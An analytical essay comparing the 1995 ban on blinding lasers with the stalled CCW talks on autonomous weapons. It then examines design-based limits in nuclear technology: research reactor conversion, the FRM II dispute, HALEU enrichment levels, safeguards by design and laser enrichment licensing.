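In October 1995, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. No army had yet used one in battle. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, proposed this ban as the model for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the treaty that contains the laser ban. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on the subject.

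### How the laser ban came about

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. Such beams are especially dangerous to the eye because its lens focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, so even a low-energy laser can destroy sight in a fraction of a second. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), American companies began developing lasers as weapons against eyes and optical sights in the mid-1970s. At about the same time, some government experts at two conferences on conventional weapons thought that lasers for use against people were unlikely in the near future.

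Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the talks on the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but other states rejected it, according to Watts (2015) in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. The CCW is a framework treaty to which parties can add protocols on particular weapons. Sweden tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), who was a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in the weapons objected and most of the others thought they were science fiction.

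The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to establish the facts. The first two dealt mainly with the technology and its effects on the eye. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. But rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Lasers would therefore often permanently blind soldiers who would otherwise have recovered from their wounds.

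At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but most participants wanted a specific treaty rule.

In 1993 France created an opportunity for a protocol on blinding lasers by requesting a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden lobbied persistently to leave room for a new protocol. The ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and won over medical associations and veterans' groups. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

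By then blinding lasers were close to production. The United States had, by some estimates, spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding any system. It had at least five prototypes and had taken two vehicle-mounted systems to the 1991 Gulf War. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which was designed to be mounted on an M16 rifle and could blind someone up to a kilometre away. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair and promised in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes.

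Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because governments could no longer dismiss the danger as remote. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, which prompted a high-level review in the Pentagon. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defence Secretary William Perry to support a ban.

The American position then changed quickly. On 31 August the military awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers and 25 training versions, the start of a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day, Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and would support negotiations. His deputy cancelled the laser programme on 5 October, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

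Doswald-Beck notes that Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on its warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it, so the usual statement that the ban on blinding lasers came before deployment needs qualification.

### What the protocol prohibits

The first of the protocol's four short articles forbids parties from using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and from transferring them to anyone. The table shows how these bans apply to different activities.

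| Activity | Status under the 1995 protocol |
|---|---|
| Using a laser specifically designed to blind permanently | Forbidden |
| Transferring such a laser to a state or armed group | Forbidden |
| Researching, developing, testing, making or storing one | Allowed |
| Using a laser designed only to dazzle temporarily | Allowed, with precautions against blinding |
| Using a rangefinder that happens to blind someone | Allowed, with precautions against blinding |
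| Using a laser against optical equipment | Allowed, but disputed if a person is looking through the equipment |

The negotiators argued most about intention. The American delegation proposed the words "specifically designed", which it said would cover a weapon for which blinding was only one of several functions. The French delegation read this as "exclusively designed", which would have exempted almost any weapon that could also damage a sensor. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators worded the final text to ban a weapon even if blinding is only one of its combat functions.

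Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria had more success with the ban on transfers, which it wanted in order to stop parties from passing the weapon to states outside the treaty.

Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The second article therefore makes the state responsible for taking "all feasible precautions", such as training. Germany replied that governments should worry more about the victims of blinding than about potential war criminals.

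The exemption for optical equipment could have become a large loophole. A laser can disable an electronic camera without affecting the person watching the screen, but binoculars have no electronics to disable and pass the beam to the user's eye. An ordinary pair with sevenfold magnification can increase the laser light entering the eye about fiftyfold. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone who is using binoculars is direct and deliberate, so the exemption for "incidental or collateral" effects cannot apply.

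The delegates had difficulty even defining blindness. They adopted a threshold from eye tests, which counts people as seriously disabled if they have to stand within 20 feet to see what others can see from 200. A specialist had told them that this measures blurring, as from a cataract, whereas a laser burns a hole in the field of vision. Some delegations insisted on a numerical threshold so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it too.

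The protocol provides for no inspections or complaints procedure. It applies to war, but the manufacturer of the American rifle laser had also advertised the weapon for hostage crises and anti-narcotics operations.

Less than three weeks after the protocol's adoption, a US Army legal memorandum argued that the parties had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and that soldiers could therefore still blind individuals. Two members of Congress protested, and Perry rejected this interpretation in May 1996. He acknowledged that the protocol permitted research, development and production, but said that his department did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

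### Why the ban succeeded

Revulsion is the most familiar explanation for the ban on blinding lasers. Many people find deliberate blinding horrible in a way that a bullet wound is not, and the ICRC's campaign appealed to this feeling effectively. But campaigners could appeal to the same revulsion in 1986, when it achieved almost nothing, and it has not been enough to get other weapons banned. Watts compares lasers with incendiary weapons such as napalm, which cause agonising burns. States restricted the use of incendiary weapons near civilians in 1980 but left them lawful against soldiers, largely because they reach people in bunkers and caves as few other weapons can.

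Blinding lasers offered no such advantage. They need a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator may not know whether it has hit anyone. Perry found little support for them among senior officers. Jan Lodal, one of his officials, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

The low value of blinding lasers was less obvious beforehand than it seems now. American military studies in the early 1980s had called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers", and the army was about to buy 2,500 of them. It took pressure from Congress and campaigners to make the Pentagon examine the claims made for the weapon, which it found to be weak.

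The United States also had something to lose if others acquired the lasers. The US Marine Corps had warned that its troops risked blindness whenever they looked toward an enemy through binoculars or rangefinders. The ICRC's experts expected any technological lead to last 20 or 30 years at most. When the Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser, its spokesman described the decision as a chance to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon.

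The narrow definition let states agree without giving up much. Armed forces kept their rangefinders, target designators and sensor-damaging lasers, and the Pentagon gave up one rifle attachment. Without these exemptions, the United States, Britain and France would almost certainly have refused, and because the conference worked by consensus, their refusal would have blocked agreement.

The low military value of blinding lasers was probably decisive in getting them banned. Revulsion forced governments to consider a ban, and the narrow definition removed the remaining objections, but neither would have been enough if American commanders had badly wanted the weapon. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that no state had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, and suggested that the stigma of a ban may have contributed. The stigma may have helped, but the ban was also easy to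 keep because few armies wanted the weapon.

### Watts's six criteria

Watts, a law professor and army reserve lawyer, looked for features that make a weapon "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant". He reviewed attempts to restrict about a dozen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms, and arrived at six criteria. The table applies them to blinding lasers in 1995 and autonomous weapons in 2026.

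| Criterion | States accept limits more easily if the weapon... | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | adds little to what armed forces can already do | Adds little | May add a great deal |
| Novelty | has no familiar ancestor, though the record is mixed | New | New software, often in familiar drones and missiles |
| Deployment | is not yet in wide service | Prototypes | Limited but growing use |
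| Medical compatibility | causes wounds that doctors cannot treat | No treatment | Mostly ordinary blast and bullet wounds |
| Disruptiveness | does not threaten to upset the military order | Minor | Potentially major |
| Notoriety | repels the public | High | High |

Effectiveness includes reaching previously unreachable enemies and winning wars outright. Disruptiveness concerns who loses when a weapon spreads. For example, Britain repeatedly failed to get submarines banned in the twentieth century because other navies saw them as a way to threaten the British fleet.

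Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied the criteria himself. He found some features that favour regulation and others that resist it, but concluded that the resistant ones prevailed, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. This fits Müller's argument that planners will not give up a weapon whose potential they cannot judge. Watts also thought states were unlikely to accept a meaningful treaty soon, and ten years later that forecast has held.

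The criteria fit blinding lasers well, but Watts partly derived them from that case, so the fit is weak evidence for them. He also concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than a weapon's features. He adds, perhaps most usefully, that states may refuse to ban a weapon and still accept limits on how they use it.

### The autonomous weapons talks

A small group of academics, including Altmann, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Human Rights Watch published a report on autonomous weapons in 2012, and a coalition of campaign groups soon began pressing for a ban. After a UN expert raised the issue in the Human Rights Council in 2013, France helped move it to the CCW. Its parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous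 weapons systems*.

This was a fast start, but the group then moved slowly. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Campaigners called the principles vague, and none of them obliged anyone to give up a weapon. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group was not to prejudge the instrument's nature, so diplomats could work on its contents while disagreeing about whether it would be a treaty.

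The group's mandate ran to 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, some participants complained early that year that the latest draft no longer contained agreed language on making weapons predictable, traceable and reliable. The chairman urged delegations not to introduce new ideas. On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman told a preparatory meeting that the group had agreed on a set of elements.

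Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, about half of its 128 members. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators argued over a handful of words until after four in the morning on 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but left open whether it would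 be legally binding.

The Swiss chairman called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The governments agreed to keep working toward common rules, which was not certain beforehand. But any party can still block the result in 2028, as it could have in 2026. The talks on autonomous weapons have already lasted more than twelve years, whereas the laser protocol took 14 months from the first written proposals in the preparatory talks to adoption.

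### What armed forces fielded in the meantime

Some weapons already fitted the usual definition when the talks began. The American Phalanx gun, which protects warships, has an automatic mode in which it can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area for hours and dives onto any radar whose signals match those it is programmed to attack. Neither was designed to target people, and Phalanx usually works at sea, where there are few civilians it could hit by mistake.

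The technology then advanced faster than the diplomacy. In August 2020 a computer program beat an American fighter pilot five to nil in simulated air combat. UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones capable of attacking without a data link had pursued retreating fighters in Libya that year, though it remains unclear whether the drones chose their own targets.

It is hard to establish how much further armed forces have gone. The News International describes growing alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in conflicts including Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances but not widely. The accounts may differ partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. Evidence is also hard to get, because a drone looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program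 selects the target.

Armed forces have strong reasons to want more autonomy. An uncrewed aircraft puts no pilot at risk and can stay in the air longer. If a person controls it by satellite, the signal may arrive seconds late and an enemy may jam it, while a drone that makes its own decisions needs no signal. Radio hardly works underwater, so remote control over long distances is barely possible there. Speed is the most attractive feature, because a machine can shoot first if it decides faster than its opponent.

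### The legal and ethical arguments

Supporters of a ban argue that autonomous weapons could not obey humanitarian law. The law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could reliably tell civilians from fighters who dress like them, or weigh military advantage against people's lives.

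Opposing states reply that existing law covers such weapons. Using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, and a proper Article 36 review should reject it. The legal objection disappears if engineers can make the weapon comply. The United States has added that machines might comply better than frightened or angry soldiers do. The objection hardly arises in some settings, such as when an autonomous submarine hunts crewed submarines in the open ocean.

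The laser case gives one reason to doubt that existing law is enough. Governments disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, and Sweden argued that a general principle was too vague to settle the status of a new weapon. With a specific rule, governments did not have to settle the question one weapon at a time or rely on an army's own lawyers, who in this case had found blinding lawful in 1988.

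The ethical argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it follows every rule, because it cannot understand what it is doing and reduces the victim to data. Unlike the legal objection, this argument would still apply however much the technology improved. Human Rights Watch links it to the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases that no treaty covers.

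The ethical argument that a weapon should not kill without a person deciding on each victim has a difficulty with older weapons. Landmines also kill this way, but campaigners objected to them because children stepped on them, and seldom because no one had decided on the victim.

Many governments have settled on "meaningful human control" as a compromise. It would let diplomats avoid defining autonomy, but they would have to define "meaningful" instead, and a loose definition might permit almost anything. A strict one might rule out existing practice, because a pilot who bombs a building today may never see it clearly and may rely on other people and computers to have identified it correctly.

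### The security argument

Some arms control specialists who also favour limits on autonomous weapons think the campaign has relied too heavily on law and ethics. These arguments won over many countries, but few of those most able to build the weapons. Governments that expect a military advantage tend to treat legal and ethical questions as matters for their own lawyers. The specialists would rather persuade these governments that autonomous weapons would make them less safe.

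They emphasise the danger of speed. Suppose two automated forces face each other, each responds to the other within two seconds, and a commander needs five minutes to realise that the first shot was an accident. The machines could exchange 150 responses before anyone stopped them. If a person had to approve every response and took a minute to do so, there would be only five. Each side would still want the faster system, because the slower side might lose before its commanders understood what was happening.

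This concern applies to all automated warfare, including systems that only advise commanders, and does not depend on where autonomy begins. The specialists therefore propose that an agreement should aim mainly to slow such warfare down. Human control would follow, because people would have time to think. States could also list situations where autonomous weapons were acceptable, such as defending a clearly marked perimeter or fighting other uncrewed aircraft, and forbid them in cities.

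A built-in delay would be hard to verify, since a few lines of code could remove it. In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed putting a certified recorder in every armed uncrewed vehicle for inspectors to examine if they doubted that a human had ordered an attack. The recorder could expose a violation afterwards, but it would not prevent a state from switching to automatic operation once a war began, when the temptation would be greatest.

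The specialists are probably right that security arguments deserved more attention. The laser ban supports them, because Perry's department justified its change of policy partly by the risk that the weapon would spread. It is less clear that the campaign's choice of arguments explains the deadlock. The United States and Russia learned about crisis stability during the Cold War and have not forgotten it. They may understand the danger and still accept it in order to have the faster weapon. The CCW is also a poor place to discuss security arguments, since its purpose is to reduce the suffering that weapons cause.

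### How far the comparison holds

Human Rights Watch found five parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: both offend public conscience, threaten civilians, could spread to terrorists and repressive governments, have a disputed legal status, and could be banned without banning useful related technology. The parallel about proliferation is sound, because cheap autonomous drones could spread at least as easily as rifle-sized lasers, and any country's lead may not last long.

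The parallel about civilians is weaker. The 1995 conference was mainly about landmines, and at least one of the statements that Human Rights Watch quotes referred to both landmines and lasers. According to Doswald-Beck, the campaign was actually harder because lasers were *not* indiscriminate, since many officials accepted limits to protect civilians but doubted that there should be limits on harming soldiers.

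Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concludes that the case for a ban is therefore stronger. The need for a ban may be greater, but by Watts's criteria the potential to transform warfare makes agreement much less likely. The American government gave up its lasers after finding that it had no real use for them, and a comparable review of autonomy is unlikely to reach the same conclusion.

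Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than blinding lasers. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) praises the laser protocol for drawing a clear line early and leaving other uses of lasers alone. But that line depends on what a weapon's designers intended, and governments tolerated the lack of verification because little was at stake. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon through software, and a state that suspected a rival of cheating would have much more reason to worry than it would with lasers.

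The same article draws a more useful lesson: forbid the worst use and regulate the rest. It proposes banning systems that select and attack *people* without meaningful human control, and permitting others under rules about record-keeping and human supervision. Guns that shoot down missiles could then remain in service, as laser rangefinders did in 1995. This is a better proposal than banning all autonomy, and it resembles the agreement that worked for lasers. Its weakness is again that the banned weapons would have military value. Drones in Ukraine attack soldiers as well as vehicles, and an army short of troops or facing heavy jamming will not readily give up a weapon that can find enemy soldiers by itself.

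If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters could negotiate outside the CCW. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this with landmines when CCW members would accept only restrictions, and the result was the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. That treaty stigmatised landmines and greatly reduced their use, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could begin with the roughly 100 countries that already want binding rules. But the main military powers would remain free to develop these weapons, and recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty suggest that some members might leave if they feared a neighbour that had autonomous weapons.

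## Nuclear technology designed to be harder to misuse

A design-based limit is a design feature that makes a technology harder to misuse while keeping its peaceful use. For example, a research reactor can run on uranium that is unsuitable for bombs. Rules and inspections work only while people obey and enforce them, but this uranium remains unsuitable even if a government expels the inspectors or thieves get past the guards. Some physical limits are also harder to undo than a delay written into an autonomous weapon's software.

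The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) distinguishes between guarding weapons-usable uranium and eliminating it. Guarding includes fences, access controls, bookkeeping and checks on staff. The report describes guarding as impermanent and potentially imperfect, and considers elimination more effective "once it is completed", though reactors still need guarding until then.

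Preventive arms control requires states to agree, so a design-based limit does not qualify by itself. Reactor conversion, the main nuclear example, has mostly been a cooperative programme led by the United States, and no treaty requires it.

### The hope of denaturing

The idea of designing nuclear technology to be harder to misuse is almost as old as the bomb. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority carry out all dangerous nuclear work, while nations and private organisations could do safe work under licence. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the government committee and its board of consultants.

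Part of the plan relied on "denaturing" nuclear material, which means mixing in another isotope of the same element to make it less suitable for explosives. Isotopes of an element differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so they are hard to separate chemically. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* counted small reactors with denatured fuel among the safe activities, provided they ran at too low a power to produce dangerous quantities of new bomb material.

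Some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, called together a group of its scientists to correct this belief. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Bethe, signed the statement in the Department of State's press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that some denatured materials could still explode, though much less effectively.

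Denaturing gives inspectors more time to detect a breakout because reversing it takes time. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had a plant. By the earlier formula for random inspections, two visits a year would have an 86 per cent chance of catching a one-year breakout.

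Making nuclear material harder to misuse proved particularly difficult with plutonium, and uranium was a better candidate. Ordinary reactor operation produces a mixture of plutonium isotopes that is less convenient for weapons, but in 1962 the United States successfully tested a device that used reactor-grade plutonium.

### Enrichment and the 20 per cent line

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share by removing uranium-238, usually in centrifuges that separate the two isotopes by their small difference in mass.

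| Material | Uranium-235 | Other uranium atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Uranium needed to supply 1 kg of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 140 | 141 kg |
| Typical upper limit for power plant fuel | 5% | 19 | 20 kg |
| Low-enriched research reactor fuel | 19.75% | 4 | 5.1 kg |
| Highly enriched research reactor fuel | 93% | 0.08 | 1.1 kg |

Uranium is internationally classed as "highly enriched" at 20 per cent or above, and governments treat uranium below that level as unsuitable for direct use in a weapon. When the United States began exporting research reactors in the 1950s, it mostly supplied fuel below 20 per cent. It later supplied highly enriched fuel, which produced a more intense flow of neutrons from a smaller core. By the late 1970s most research reactors used highly enriched fuel, and in 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme to convert them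 to low-enriched fuel.

### Why conversion needs denser fuel

Suppose engineers want to keep the same amount of uranium-235 in a reactor while reducing the enrichment from 93 to 19.75 per cent. The total amount of uranium must rise by a factor of

93 / 19.75 = 4.7

Reactors that switch to lower-enriched fuel need slightly more uranium-235, because the added uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons. A large core may have room for the extra uranium, but fitting it in is a serious problem for FRM II, a 20-megawatt research reactor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). BGZ (2025), the company responsible for storing the reactor's used fuel, explains that researchers aim the neutrons at samples only millimetres or centimetres across, so the source must be small too. The whole core is a single fuel element, which lasts 60 days.

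That element holds about 8 kilograms of uranium, and a low-enriched version with the same amount of uranium-235 would hold about 38. The present fuel contains up to 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and fitting the extra uranium into the same space would require a density of about 14 grams. Standard low-enriched research reactor fuel reaches about 4.8 grams, and fuel with uranium-molybdenum particles scattered through aluminium reaches about 8. Only a solid, or "monolithic", foil of uranium-molybdenum alloy is dense enough, at about 15 grams. Designers can also change the shape of the core, but only slightly.

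### What conversion has achieved

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, reports in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) that 111 facilities have been converted or verified as shut since 1978. The number of reactors is probably nearer 106, since an earlier total of 109 in NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* included five plants that make medical isotopes. The total also includes closures, which needed no new fuel.

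The latest addition was a facility at Kyoto University, where two cores needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. The United States and Japan spent a decade on the project, with help from South Korea and France. But the Kyoto facility runs at almost no power, so it provides little evidence of how such a fuel behaves in the heat and radiation of a reactor like FRM II.

Closing a reactor does not remove its fuel. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports that a team removed about 13.5 kilograms of uranium in 2026 from a reactor that had been shut since the early 1990s. For roughly thirty years, protecting that uranium from theft had depended on guards.

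The loss in performance varies. Many ordinary research reactors lost only a few per cent of their neutrons, and some made up the loss with better fuel or a better core layout. Powerful reactors have less margin for such losses. American plans have involved raising the power of the University of Missouri's reactor from 10 to 12 megawatts, and that of the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee from 85 to around 100, to compensate for the neutrons that the extra uranium-238 absorbs. Higher power means more heat to remove and requires another safety case.

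NNSA lists five high-performance reactors in the United States and one each in Belgium, France and Germany that still need new fuels. The Belgian reactor, BR2, supplies about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, which hospitals use to diagnose heart disease and cancer. Its operators often rearrange the core between cycles, so engineers had to show that the new fuel would be safe in many layouts. They submitted the safety assessment in 2026 and hope for approval in 2027, according to *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026).

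### The dispute over FRM II

FRM II is the most contested case because its builders chose highly enriched uranium long after the conversion programme had begun. In the 1990s, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proposed a larger low-enriched core that would run at higher power. The Munich designers rejected it, arguing that it would delay the project and make the reactor a poorer neutron source. Physicists in the German group IANUS were among the critics of their choice. Russia agreed to supply fuel, and the reactor began regular operation in 2005.

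Critics objected that a rich country with other options was reviving trade in weapons-usable material, which would make it harder to persuade other countries to give up such material. The used fuel is also a concern because one 60-day cycle uses up only roughly a fifth of the uranium-235, leaving the element highly enriched. The operators replied that they guard the material well and that no low-enriched fuel at the time could match the reactor's performance.

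The 2003 operating licence was a compromise. It required conversion to fuel enriched to at most 50 per cent as soon as a new fuel was developed, qualified and commercially available, according to *Confirmed in last instance* (2025), a statement from MLZ, the research centre that uses the reactor. The federal and Bavarian governments separately agreed on a deadline of 2010 and later moved it to 2018, but the reactor was not converted by either date. Bund Naturschutz, an environmental group, challenged the continued use of highly enriched fuel in court but lost in Bavaria in 2024. The Federal Administrative Court rejected its last appeal in 2025.

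The condition the courts applied was weak because it depended on the existence of a fuel that few other reactors needed. Manufacturers had little commercial reason to develop that fuel, and the operator could lawfully continue without it. The matter would have been easiest to settle before construction, when engineers could still have enlarged the core. Once they had built the reactor around one small fuel element, conversion required a fuel that nobody could yet make. This is good evidence that limits become harder to impose over time, though in this case the entrenched design was a civilian one.

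The operators have since aimed for enrichment below 20 per cent, which is lower than the licence requires. TUM's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (2025) reports that two low-enriched fuel plates withstood two cycles in Belgium's BR2 under conditions like those in FRM II, although other materials had failed similar tests. TUM, which operates the reactor, also expects the new core to maintain its scientific performance over a 60-day cycle, but nobody has yet run such a core.

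A 2020 agreement required the licensing documents by the end of 2025. TUM applied on 17 December 2025, "as planned" according to FRM II's *The way to conversion*. But the Bavarian government told a Green member of parliament that the application included no supporting documents, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 28.01.2026* (2026). When another Green member asked why, the science ministry replied that only the monolithic fuel would work, and that the remaining documents depended on developing and testing it. Its answer, in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 10.02.2026* (2026), gave no date for conversion.

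In November 2026 the French company Framatome announced that it had made the first two fuel plates at their final dimensions. To prove the manufacturing method, it used depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that the next step is a test assembly with low-enriched fuel, which engineers plan to irradiate in 2028.

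FRM II is producing no neutrons. It last operated at power on 16 March 2020 (Pichlmaier, Jeschke and Schätzlein, *Status and Outlook*, 2025), and the operators are still replacing the central channel, a component in the reactor pool. The FRM II news page listed no restart between August and early October 2026. If the reactor restarts before the new fuel is ready, it may legally use highly enriched uranium again.

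### Is just under 20 per cent low enough?

High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, would reduce the risk of misuse at the Munich research reactor but might increase it at power plants. Several companies are designing small power reactors that use HALEU. Having more uranium-235 in each kilogram of fuel allows a smaller core, longer periods between refuelling, or both. In power plants, HALEU would replace fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less, and one power reactor may need tonnes of it, whereas a research reactor needs kilograms.

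In *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, published in *Science* in 2024, the physicist R. Scott Kemp and four colleagues, including Garwin, argued that the 20 per cent enrichment limit had suited small research reactors, but that the quantities planned for some new power reactors could be enough for a weapon without further enrichment. They asked for a new review by experts from the American weapons laboratories. If the review confirmed the danger, they thought a limit of 10 to 12 per cent would be a reasonable compromise.

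Further enrichment is the less disputed danger. For every atom of uranium-235, an enrichment plant starts with about 140 other uranium atoms. When the uranium reaches 19.75 per cent enrichment, the plant has removed 136 of them and only four remain. This count is a rough guide to the effort, but it shows why 20 per cent is much closer to 90 per cent than it appears. A country with a stock of HALEU and some centrifuges would have a considerable head start. Someone without an enrichment plant could not use this route, so the claim about direct use matters a great deal for the risk of terrorism.

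Supporters of the new reactors answer that governments have relied on the 20 per cent line for decades, and that regulators already demand stronger protection for HALEU than for ordinary power plant fuel. They consider using HALEU directly in a bomb impractical, and expect a state that wanted a bomb to enrich the uranium further, which inspectors could detect. Some of the fuels are also hard to process because manufacturers seal the uranium inside tiny ceramic-coated particles. A limit of 10 or 12 per cent would rule out some compact designs or force their developers to start again.

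These are good arguments for guards and inspections, but they partly support the objection, since low-enriched fuel was originally attractive because it depended less on either. The technical dispute about direct use is hard for outsiders to settle because the decisive calculations are secret. A classified review with a published conclusion would help, and it would cost far less if done before companies have built many reactors.

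The Friedensgutachten agrees with the critics and advises Germany to press for new reactors that avoid HALEU. It adds that buyers would also become dependent on Russia, the only commercial producer. American policy, by contrast, supports the supply of HALEU. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how the agency dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium to make HALEU for industry. This eliminates some bomb material, but it also supports a market that may later need new enrichment plants.

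### Planning inspections into a plant

Engineers can also design a plant so that inspectors can do their work, an approach called safeguards by design. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material. In an ordinary power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, each several metres long, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. The IAEA operates more than 1,300 surveillance cameras, according to the Friedensgutachten.

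Counting individual fuel items does not suit some new reactors. In a pebble-bed reactor, hundreds of thousands of fuel balls the size of a tennis ball move slowly through the core. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is a liquid, so inspectors must measure what flows through the pipes instead. If designers consult inspectors early, they can give the plant fewer exits for fuel, install measuring instruments where the material has to pass, and leave a clear view for cameras. Once the plant is radioactive, adding an instrument may require a long shutdown or be impossible.

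The IAEA has tried to start discussing new plants with states sooner. Its older rules did not require a state to supply design information until about six months before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. In 1992 the agency began asking for it as soon as a state decided to build, though early notice still depends on the state's willingness to give it. Iran accepted the change in 2003 but stopped applying it in 2007, and in 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain at Fordow.

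Commercial incentives are also mixed. The United States has nuclear weapons, so the treaty does not oblige it to accept inspections, and an American company that builds its first reactor at home may put off planning for them. Its reactors will be subject to inspection, though, if it exports them to countries without nuclear weapons. NNSA now helps American firms include safeguards in their designs, and the Friedensgutachten recommends that governments ask this of the industry generally. Safeguards such as well-placed cameras give no protection once the inspectors have left, whereas low-enriched fuel still does.

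### The laser enrichment petition

Laser enrichment raised the question of whether a regulator should assess a technology's danger before licensing it. Lasers tuned to the right wavelength act on uranium-235 and leave uranium-238 largely unaffected, which makes it possible to separate them. A successful laser plant might be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less electricity, so a secret one would be harder to find. South Korean scientists had already used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, without declaring the work to the IAEA.

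In 2009 a company led by General Electric and Hitachi applied to build a commercial plant in North Carolina that would enrich uranium with lasers. The following year the American Physical Society petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment from anyone seeking a licence to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. The assessment would examine, before approval, whether a plant would make it easier for other countries to build nuclear weapons in secret.

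The commission licensed the plant in September 2012 without such a requirement, and rejected the petition in 2013. It considered its existing rules on protecting nuclear material and classified information sufficient. Those rules address theft and leaks, but a successful plant could encourage imitators without either, by proving that the method works and is profitable. But the United States, France and Japan had all abandoned earlier laser programmes after long efforts, which suggests that imitation would be difficult. An assessment could have weighed these points, but only after the company had done much of the development, and it could not have bound other countries.

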